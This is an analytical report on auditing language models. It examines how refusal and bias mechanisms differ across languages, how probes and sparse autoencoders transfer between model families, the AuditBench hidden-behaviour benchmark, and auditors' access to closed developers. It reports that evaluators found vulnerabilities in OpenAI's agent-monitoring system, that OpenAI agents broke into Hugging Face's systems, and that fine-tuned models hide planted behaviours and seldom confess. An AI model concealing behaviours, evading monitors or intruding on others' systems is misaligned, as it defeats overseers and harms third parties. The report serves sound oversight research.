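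An auditor also can't infer a refusal rate from the geometry. As a check on behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model begins its answer with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". It averaged about 1 per cent, but the differences between languages didn't follow the geometry. Hausa, which retains almost nothing of the English direction, had the highest probability (3.57 per cent for literal prompts), while Swahili had 0.22 per cent. This proxy misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language (Qwen answered some Twi prompts in French), so it doesn't show how often these models would refuse a harmful request in Hausa either.

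It also matters whether the models understood the requests. In one Swahili example, Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. The main text presents this as proof that the model understood and failed to refuse, but a note beside the example describes its understanding as limited. A developer needs to improve the safety training if its model understands such requests and complies. But if the model barely understands Swahili, its answers may be of little use to a criminal, and the more urgent problem is that it doesn't work for Swahili speakers in general.

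Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and recommend causal tests. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, ran such tests on nine languages besides English, including Swahili but none of the other three. They looked for connections between neurons that are involved in refusals both in English and in another language. Disabling this small set of shared connections raised the success rate of harmful requests from 31 to 53 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, while disabling random sets of the same size made almost no difference.

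Llama therefore seems to have a safety mechanism that several languages share. Signals in low-resource languages could still be weak, because many prompts in those languages may fail to activate the mechanism. Miao and colleagues found that refusals tended to be more reliable in languages with a larger shared part, which fits this explanation. Their method also produced a puzzling result in Qwen3-8B. Disabling the shared part raised the success rate to 92 per cent, but disabling the larger set that contains it raised the rate to only 83 per cent, so the effects of the parts can't simply be added together.

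### Safety features that also encode the language

Sparse autoencoder features might be more precise than a single direction, but they can mix safety with language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. For each language at each layer, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful response, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the language. Their entanglement score is the average cosine between the direction each safety feature adds to the activations and the direction added by the most similar language feature.

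In the late layers, where the safety signals are strongest, the average score for harm features rose to 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen but fell to roughly 0.1 in Gemma. To find out whether the overlap matters, Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the harm features while the models answered in Hindi. This made harmful answers rarer in all three models. But Llama and Qwen, with scores above 0.5 at the chosen layers, also tended to stop writing in Hindi, while Gemma, with a score of 0.04, largely kept to it. In another test, replacing Vietnamese features with Chinese ones reduced the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points but had almost no such effect in Llama.

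Upadhyaya and Sikdar propose using the score to audit models before deployment. An auditor could use it to detect that a "harm" feature is partly a "Hindi" feature, whose activity may differ between languages for reasons unrelated to harm. But the score predicts the side effects of altering the model, and an auditor is more likely to want to know how reliably the model refuses. The evidence for the prediction in Hindi also comes mostly from the difference between Gemma and the other two models. Qwen was slightly more entangled than Llama, yet produced fluent answers slightly more often (79 per cent against 76).

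The proposed audit also takes more work than computing the score, which, as Upadhyaya and Sikdar point out, anyone can do from the autoencoder's weights without generating text. An auditor must first choose the features, which requires a large set of responses labelled as harmful or harmless in every language. In this study, language models did the labelling, and the prompts were translations from English.

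English was the most isolated of the eight languages. In Llama's late layers, the top safety features for English and for any other language overlapped by at most about 3 per cent. An auditor who compiled a list of harm features from English prompts would mostly be monitoring the wrong features in Hindi. This low overlap need not contradict Wang and colleagues, because a direction averages over many features and could stay similar while the five most informative ones change.

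For the bank, discrimination matters more than refusals. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, searched three models for neurons that push them towards stereotypes. They gave a model a sentence such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and measured how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for "Women" over "Men". They kept the 500 neurons that contributed most in each of four languages. Any two languages shared between 6.6 and 30.6 per cent of these, with the most overlap between English and Chinese and little between Filipino and the others.

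Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the models encode bias largely separately in each language. The overlap is still far above chance, because two random sets of 500 neurons from models of this size would share almost none. The figures for Filipino may also be low simply because the search there was for a partly different set of biases. The Filipino data covered only gender and sexuality, while the study as a whole covered seven kinds of bias.

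Suppressing the neurons cut the measured bias in Llama by 85 per cent, but also lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 10 percentage points. The benefit varied between languages without a clear pattern. It was largest for German in Llama and Gemma, but smallest for German in Olmo, an openly released model trained mainly on English. If the bank reported that it had disabled the neurons behind biased decisions in English, the auditor could not assume that the repair would also work in Filipino.

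### Who writes the prompts and labels the features

Gamboa and colleagues studied only four languages because, as far as they knew, no others had culturally appropriate human translations of both datasets they needed. Most of the other studies depend on machine translation. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations and was least confident about Bashkir. One prompt asks for a defamatory article about a U.S. president. The Bashkir version is still about a U.S. president, so it tests whether the model recognises an American example of harm in another language. It doesn't test how the model handles the rumours or slurs that Bashkir speakers meet.

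Adapting the prompts, the obvious remedy, is hard to do consistently. In one of Oppong and colleagues' Swahili examples, about opening a fake bank account, the adapted version only replaces the word for "fake", which is too small a change to test anything cultural. In a Hausa example, the English prompt asks whether American Indians are genetically less capable, but the adapted version asks about a different group, people of India who were born in America. Given such variation, it is not surprising that adaptation had no uniform effect in the study.

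Closely translated prompts let auditors compare languages but miss local harms. Prompts written from scratch cover those harms, but they are no longer the same test in each language. Auditors could reasonably use both and keep the results separate. They would use the translated set to check whether the model treats the same request alike in two languages, and the local set to check how it handles requests that matter in one country. They should not use the local results to rank countries.

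Even a perfect translation can change how a model interprets a question. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages, with all cultural references removed. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English. When the researchers translated the answers into English, the judge could still usually identify the culture associated with the original language from the content.

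Some of this difference may be desirable. A person who asks in Hindi how to get a first loan probably wants to hear about Indian lenders. Lower quality is a defect, but the measure of quality here depends on the judge's standards. Jain and Chopra checked for bias by translating English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English, and the answers originally written in English still scored higher. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply scored Hindi text lower, but it may still have scored answers higher for containing the kind of advice that models give in English.

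The labels on features raise the same problem. A label based on American texts describes how the feature responds to American texts. A feature labelled "ethnicity" might respond to "Black" and "Hispanic" but not to surnames that mark an applicant as Kikuyu or Luo, two of Kenya's larger ethnic groups. An auditor who saw that the feature was inactive on Kenyan applications could wrongly conclude that the assistant ignores ethnicity. To avoid this mistake, the auditor would need annotators who know Kenya, and would have to show them texts on which the feature should be active if the label is accurate, as well as texts on which it is active.

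### Whose norm an auditor applies

Even if the measure and the prompts are sound in every language, auditors could still disagree about the result, because what a model ought to refuse varies with culture and law, as Ivanova notes. Some countries punish insults to the head of state that others protect as satire. If a model writes such satire in one language and refuses in another, its internal signal for refusal may be working properly in both cases, and whether either answer is a failure depends on which norm the auditor applies.

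Norms on discrimination in lending also vary. Countries protect different groups by law, and even within the United States, jurisdictions disagree on whether unequal effects alone amount to discrimination. An auditor can't infer which norm applies from the language of an application, since Swahili is used in both Kenya and Tanzania, and English in dozens of countries. Names that suggest ethnicity in the United States are also of little use for testing a model in Kenya.

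One option is a universal core, a short list of requirements that almost everyone accepts, such as refusing to help build weapons of mass destruction. The auditor tests these in every language and can compare the results. But the core leaves out contested questions, including much of what people want to know about a lending system. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in the core, and if it is built from existing datasets, those decisions will mostly have been made in English.

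Auditors could instead use local criteria. They would take the requirement from the law where the bank uses the assistant and ask people there to write the prompts. This fits the ordinary idea of an audit best, because the auditor doesn't have to find a universal criterion. But a developer that sells one model in 50 countries would face many separate audits whose results nobody could compare. Local law may also be unjust. If it requires a model to refuse questions about a religious minority, an auditor can truthfully report that the model complies, but shouldn't call the model fair.

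Reporting by group means publishing a separate result for each language or community instead of an average. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 complied with harmful requests at an average rate of 6.8 per cent across 14 languages. The rate in Yoruba was 56.6 per cent, and without Yoruba the average would be about 3 per cent. Separate results show where the model is weak without anyone having to decide how much that language should count.

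The main drawback of testing each language separately is the number of prompts required. To measure a rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 460 prompts per language. The 24 official languages of the European Union would require about 11,000 prompts, and native speakers would have to write or check nearly all of them. Separate results also don't resolve the disagreement about norms, because each rate still depends on somebody's definition of a harmful request.

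Local criteria and separate reporting would work well together for the lending assistant in Kenya. Kenyan law would supply the criterion, and the auditor could test the assistant against it with matched applications in Swahili and English. None of this requires access to activations. An internal measure would be worth adding only if it detected something that the matched applications miss, and the auditor would first have to validate it in Swahili.

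To validate the measure for refusals in Swahili, an auditor compares it with whether the model actually refuses, and an auditor who has reliable refusal rates in Swahili has little further need of the measure. It could add more in the search for hidden properties, which the model's behaviour may not reveal. But validating it for that purpose requires test models that conceal something in Swahili, and none of the cross-language studies discussed here built any.

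## Audits across model families and versions

Suppose the bank moves its lending assistant from Gemma 3 to a Qwen model, or fine-tunes Gemma again. The auditor has a probe for ethnicity, a list of labelled features and an estimate of how often each tool works, all from the old assistant. Premise 4 requires findings to mean the same thing across models as well as languages, so the auditor has to know how much of this they can reuse.

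### Why a tool belongs to one model

A probe is a list of weights, one for each number in a model's activations. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers per token and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe for one doesn't fit the other. Equal lengths don't help, because which numbers carry which information is largely an accident of training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

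Some reports of failed transfer are weak evidence that two models represent a concept differently. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for moral frameworks on a Llama model and a Qwen model, then tested each probe on the other model at every layer. Even at the best layer, performance was 32.5 to 47.6 per cent worse than that of the target model's own probe, and no better than always predicting the target's usual mix of frameworks. The study concludes that model-specific components dominate. But its description suggests that nobody translated the activations between models first, in which case the probes would have failed even if both models represented morality in the same way.

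A fine-tuned version is an easier case because it starts from its base model's weights and keeps roughly the same activation space. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used one SAE, trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B, for all 56 fine-tuned models. But they recomputed the steering directions for every model, because the same pair of prompts produced a different activation difference in each. An SAE trained on the base model may also lack a feature for something that only the fine-tuning introduced, which is often what the auditor is looking for.

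### Translating a direction into another model

If two models represent the same information in different coordinate systems, an auditor may be able to translate between them. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear formula that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then used the formula to transfer three tools: a refusal direction, a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and a probe for positive or negative film reviews.

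They measured success as recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

*E*<sub>0</sub> is the result without the tool. Suppose a model refuses no harmless requests without an added direction, 60 per cent of them when researchers add its own refusal direction, and 45 per cent when they add the carried direction. Recovery is then 75 per cent.

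| Prompts used to fit the formula | Refusal: recovery | Correct answers, science questions (ARC): recovery | Correct answers, TruthfulQA: recovery | Film reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The target models' own film-review probes averaged 89.5 per cent. Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect, so the carried-over direction had a specific effect.

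The rows differ because maths problems contain no contrast between harmful and harmless requests. A formula fitted on them therefore cannot locate that contrast in the second model, and it shrinks the refusal direction almost to nothing. Armstrong and colleagues use this to derive a coverage score, from 0 to 1, that measures how much the fitting prompts vary along the tool's direction. For refusal, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. An auditor can compute the score without labels from the new model.

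This is the best evidence so far that model families share some internal structure. Linear CKA, a separate measure of similarity, also supports this conclusion. It compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another, and it averaged 0.84 at the middle layers, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the prompts.

Transferring a direction from another model helps an auditor less than the table suggests. Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless prompts were enough to transfer the refusal direction, but anyone with those prompts can build the direction from scratch in the new model, which recovered 97 per cent. Transfer saved more work on the science questions, where it was equivalent to about 25 labelled examples. The researchers also left out target models whose own tool had too little effect, such as Mistral 7B, which refused only 9 per cent of harmful requests. An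 auditor doesn't know beforehand whether an unfamiliar model has the same problem.

The larger difficulty is that the auditor has to supply the kind of prompts the tool requires. This is easy for refusals, but the auditor doesn't know which prompts would trigger a secret instruction to favour certain borrowers.

Bakker and Louizos avoid the fitted formula by choosing a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describing each new text by the angles between its activations and those of every anchor. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, and the tenth angle refers to the tenth anchor in every model, whatever the model's size. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore be applied directly to another's.

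These probes detected unsafe answers with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88 on two datasets when tested on their own model, and 0.86 and 0.84 after transfer. Transfer reduced performance more when the researchers fixed the false-positive rate at 10 per cent, which is closer to how an auditor would use a probe. Results were erratic when the probes were transferred to three newer models from outside the original pool. On one of the two datasets, the AUROC was 0.79 for OLMo 3, 0.63 for Gemma 3 and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although these estimates are rough because the newer models gave few unsafe answers.

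On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B performed near chance, while a probe trained on that model did well, so the information was present but the transferred probes failed to detect it. This failure should worry an auditor more than the averages do. Detecting it required labelled examples from the target model, so auditors need some labels to validate a tool even when they can transfer it without any.

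### Autoencoders and the random seed

SAEs raise a more basic doubt because two of them can differ even when the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that write them back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

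SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 per cent of their features on a small Pythia model and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, where the SAE had about 131,000 features. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features were not noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it was active.

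Earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attributed such results to smaller SAEs and an older design, and also found more overlap between seeds with that design. Overlap fell as SAEs grew, so the problem is probably worse for the large SAEs that a capable model needs.

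Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a milder reading. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model and the SAE are smaller and the test of similarity is looser. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations in every run, but the SAEs divided up that region differently.

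This should reassure an auditor only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by the average effect on reconstruction and prediction, and a secret instruction that affects one applicant in a thousand would hardly change either average. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, so if the feature that reveals the instruction is rare, it may be among those that depend on the seed. A clean result from a single SAE could then be due partly to the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recur. This gives a more stable SAE of nearly the same quality, but it could also discard the rare feature.

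The same doubt applies when researchers compare SAEs from different models or layers. Armstrong and colleagues cite work in which similar features recur across language models, but they did not test any SAE features or circuits themselves. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its open collection for the Gemma 2 models. They suspect this is why another team matched features between neighbouring layers so well.

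An auditor who trains one SAE on the activations of two models at once doesn't have to match their features afterwards. But this method looks for a common list of features, so it partly assumes that the models share features, which is something the auditor is trying to find out. When the bank adopts a third model, the auditor has to train the SAE again.

### Does the ranking of tools hold on a second family?

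For audits, shared structure matters less than whether a tool that works well on one model family also works well on another. AuditBench could be used to test this, because its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the same hidden behaviours into a Qwen 3 model. On the Llama models, black-box tools that generate many prompts beat every white-box tool. The paper lists the Qwen model at 14 billion parameters, but the blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues lists it at 32 billion, so anyone who cites the Qwen suite should check the released weights.

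Sheshadri and colleagues ranked the tools on Llama alone, and they warn that the ranking may differ on other models. Their second suite, which uses Qwen models, doesn't yet settle whether it does. They report in the appendix that the Qwen models show the behaviours and seldom confess to them.

The closest thing to a second test is *Introspection Adapters*, which uses an adapter to make a model describe what it has learned. On the Llama suite, an agent with the adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool in that comparison. The current AuditBench paper puts its best black-box tool at 58 per cent, so the lead may partly reflect an earlier version of the benchmark. On Qwen3-14B, adapters made the models name their AuditBench behaviour in only about 10 per cent of answers. Comparable adapters on Llama averaged between 26 and 41 per cent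 on part of the suite, depending on what they were trained with.

Size alone, rather than model family, could account for much of the gap between the Qwen and Llama models, because the Qwen model is a fifth the size of the Llama model. Within the Qwen 3 family, accuracy on behaviours similar to the training examples rose from 38 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77 per cent at 14 billion.

The ranking isn't stable within the Llama family either. Steering models towards honesty was the worst tool in AuditBench. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the tool with different examples of honest and dishonest text and a different way of applying the direction. On the models trained with documents, its success rate rose from 35–39 per cent to 83–91 per cent, level with the best black-box tool. An auditor who had dropped honesty steering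 because of the benchmark would have rejected the technique on the basis of one implementation. Until someone runs a fixed set of tools on both suites, a statement such as "white-box tools do worse" applies only to particular tools on one base model.

### What it costs to start again

If tools don't carry over reliably, the auditor may have to build them for each model. The cost of full coverage with SAEs can be estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Suppose the auditor trains one SAE per layer with 131,072 features, about the size that Paulo and Belrose used for Llama. Each feature needs one list of 4,096 numbers to detect it and another to write it back, so one SAE has

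$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion weights}.$$

Suppose also that training uses 8 billion tokens, as it did for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, that each stored number takes two bytes, and that training takes about six operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb.

| One SAE for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Weights in all SAEs | 34 billion |
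| Stored activations | 2.1 petabytes |
| Training computation | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations |
| Features to label | 4.2 million |
| Short texts needed to check the labels | 840 million |

Together, the SAEs are more than four times as large as the model they describe. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would still finish the computation in about 1,100 hours, which an audit firm could afford. The auditor can avoid most of the storage by training on activations as the model produces them, but must then rerun the model for each new attempt. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and activations twice as wide, the values in the first three rows grow about fivefold. Using three seeds instead of one would then triple the weights and the training computation.

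Labelling is the main constraint. The last row assumes that a language model checks each label against 200 texts, as in Paulo and Belrose's scoring. None of the rows include validation, which requires test versions of the audited model with known hidden behaviours.

Developers don't wait for auditors to update their tools before releasing new models. Anthropic published two system cards for new models in September 2026, three weeks apart. At that pace, an auditor who needs two months to build and validate tools would always be reporting on a model that customers had stopped using. Smaller changes also matter. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes lost some accuracy when the prompt was shortened. When they fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals after training the probes, anchored probes kept more of their performance than ordinary ones.

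One response is to build a tool once for a base model and use it on every fine-tuned version, as with introspection adapters. The main adapter took a lot of compute to build, because it drew on about 600 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, but applying it to each further copy takes little. It often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, mostly ones from its own training examples. It also works less well on behaviours that were in the base model before the adapter was trained. It reported these in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the same behaviours were added later. An adapter built for this year's base model would therefore be weakest on problems that the base model already had.

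Diffing each new version against the last takes even less work and shows the auditor where to look. But the auditor has to check that any tool still works after an update, and a small check is weak evidence that it does. If the auditor plants a behaviour in five copies of the new version and the tool finds it in all five, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the tool's sensitivity to that behaviour is at least 55 per cent. If the tool found it in 20 copies out of 20, that lower bound would rise to 86 per cent. A sensible compromise would be to run a small check after every update and the full validation when the base model changes or the small check fails, and to state in the report which of the two the tool last passed.

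### When the cause lies outside one set of activations

Most of the studies so far use models in which every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-OSS-20B, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This complicates activation patching, because an expert that matters for one application may be idle for its twin. Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict whether a model will solve a maths problem. A probe transferred to GPT-OSS from another model did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), while one trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79. Probes for general-knowledge questions transferred well to GPT-OSS. Routing may have caused the failure on maths, but GPT-OSS also differs from the other models in other ways, and results from one such model aren't enough to tell which difference was responsible.

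Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which makes it hard to choose when to read their activations. Bakker and Louizos read them over the first 128 tokens of a solution. An assistant that writes 10,000 tokens about a mortgage application may change its conclusion several times after that point. A probe on the last token might only detect a conclusion that the model wrote down much earlier. The auditor can test for this by cutting the reasoning at several points, changing a sentence and letting the model continue. This test requires control over the model's text but not its activations.

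When an agent is built from several models, a complete explanation of one model can miss the cause of the agent's behavior. In the loan experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, one copy of a model wrote summaries for another copy that made the decisions, and the bias entered through the summaries. An auditor who examined only the deciding copy would find that it responded to critical language in the summary, as it should.

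In such a system, the auditor can swap messages between runs, just as activation patching swaps activations. The auditor runs twin applications through the whole system, then replaces one model's message in the second run with its message from the first, and checks whether the decision changes. If swapping the summary turns a denial into an approval, the summariser is the model to examine. The method works for any mixture of model families, including models whose weights the auditor can't see, as long as the bank logs the messages and lets the auditor alter them.

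### What can be common to all families

Regulators who want comparable audits could standardise the tool, the procedure for building it, or the test of how well it performs.

A standard tool, such as a particular set of probe weights or a particular SAE, makes sense for a single model and perhaps for its fine-tuned versions. An anchored probe can be applied unchanged to another model family, but it has failed without warning on some targets, so a regulator couldn't approve it once for all models.

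A standard procedure is more realistic. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction in the same way for all 11 models. In Qwen2.5-72B, however, the direction had no effect at the middle layer that worked for the others, so they had to apply it at a later one. The strength they needed also varied eightfold between models. An auditor following a procedure that fixed the layer and strength would have reported that Qwen2.5-72B has no refusal direction. The procedure should instead specify how the auditor chooses the layer and strength. The rebuilt honesty tool shows that a standard can also be too loose, because one that says only "steer the model towards honesty" would cover both the worst tool on the benchmark and one of the best.

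The performance test is the part most suited to a common standard. Any developer can plant the same list of behaviours in copies of its own model, mix them with clean copies, and have auditors search all of them under the same rules. Auditors can be scored in the same way, by how many planted behaviours they find and how many clean copies they wrongly flag, whether they are testing a mixture-of-experts model, a reasoning model or an agent, and whichever tools they use.

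A test that uses the same behaviours can still be harder for some model families than for others. *How to train your model organism* planted biases in clinical models and found that black-box audits tended to succeed more often on models that stated their bias more readily (a rank correlation of 0.79). If identical training left Qwen models readier than Llama models to describe their planted behaviours, auditors would appear to be better at auditing Qwen. A common test should therefore report, for each family, how strongly the models show the planted behaviours and how often they confess to them. Sheshadri and colleagues already publish both figures for their Llama and Qwen suites, so those suites would be a good starting point.

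## Access, independence and the audit report

The bank's lending assistant is an easy case for an auditor because it is built on Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret. Premise 5 of the argument for interpretability is that outside auditors can still get the access they need and report soundly on what they find. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to bring outside evaluators into their companies, on terms that critics dispute.

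### The case for more than outputs

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the standard argument for giving auditors more than prompt access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send prompts sees a tiny sample of what a model might do and can't easily tell what caused a failure. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and so search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also read activations, or fine-tune a copy of the model to find out whether it can still do something it normally refuses to do. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, cites the paper as one of several that call for controlled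 access on the grounds that prompting alone can miss information needed to test developers' claims.

Later experiments support the request for data and documents more strongly than the request for activations. In the auditing game at Anthropic, only the team without training data failed, and in AuditBench the best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. But AuditBench's white-box tools didn't include fine-tuning or searching for harmful inputs, so it provides little evidence about two of the main uses that Casper and colleagues had in mind.

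### Why developers restrict access

Anyone who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and without paying to train it, so developers have good reason to keep the weights on their own computers. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who learns how a company trains its models still knows it after the audit ends. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry evaluators working on their premises could take such knowledge to rivals. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cool-off periods, presumably for this reason.

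Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how to evade a safety monitor. But companies also have less defensible reasons for secrecy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state calls a loss of control of its AI agents. A company facing such a lawsuit may prefer that an auditor write down as little as possible.

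Except for protecting trade secrets, these reasons justify controlling what leaves the developer's premises more than limiting what an auditor sees there. Auditors can work within such controls by visiting the premises or by running their tests on a computer that neither side can look into.

### On-site work and secure enclaves

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, tried the first approach at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities.

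The researchers had deep enough access to write a 61-page report, but only OpenAI received it. The public got a broad summary, which provides independent evidence of the flaws. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so readers of the summary have only OpenAI's word for the repairs.

The second approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The hardware can sign a statement of which code the enclave is running, which is called attestation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model. Google and AVERI both approved the code. The encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted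 test prompts then entered an enclave at Google, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This kept the weights secret and prevented Google from seeing the prompts, which it could otherwise have used to train the model.

That trial tested only outputs, but an auditor could in principle run a probe inside the enclave and export only the scores. An open-ended search through SAE features would be harder to arrange, because each result affects where the auditor looks next. If both sides must approve the code in advance, such a search needs either very general code, which might leak information about the weights, or a new approval at every step.

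### Proving that the inspected model is the deployed one

An enclave establishes which model the auditor tested, but customers may be using a different one. The bank might have fine-tuned Gemma again last week or compressed it to run on cheaper chips. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can record the inspected file's hash and compare it with that of the file on the bank's servers.

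A matching file on a server doesn't prove that the server uses it. Attestation can show that it does if the hardware signs the hash of the weights it has loaded, the auditor trusts the hardware's maker, and customers' requests reach that machine. The bank could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that an answer came from weights with a given hash without revealing the weights. For large models, producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model.

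Replaying past requests is cheaper. The auditor picks logged applications, runs them through the inspected weights, and compares the probabilities of the output tokens with those the bank recorded. Small numerical differences between chips are normal, so the auditor needs a tolerance. If the bank uses a different model for a share *q* of requests, and each replay reliably exposes a substitution, the chance that *n* randomly chosen replays all look clean is

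$$P(\text{no mismatch}) = (1-q)^n.$$

If *q* is 1 per cent, 300 replays would miss the substitution about 5 per cent of the time. The auditor has to choose which requests to replay after the assistant has answered them, because otherwise the bank could use the inspected model for just those requests. The logs must also be genuine, so it helps if the auditor secretly submitted some of the replayed applications.

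The bank could change the system without changing Gemma's weights, either by editing the written instructions the model receives or by adding a rule that overrides its decisions. The auditor therefore needs a record of the instructions and rules too, and for most lending claims that record will matter as much as the hash.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The largest test so far of access to a closed developer followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

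| Assessor | What it assesses | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from that run, samples of the model's work, monitoring records |
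| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform |

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access covers agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

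Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

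The publication rules give OpenAI a lot of influence over the evidence but less over the conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and the committee receives the complete version. Apollo can also explain the effect of redactions, and OpenAI can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so in its report.

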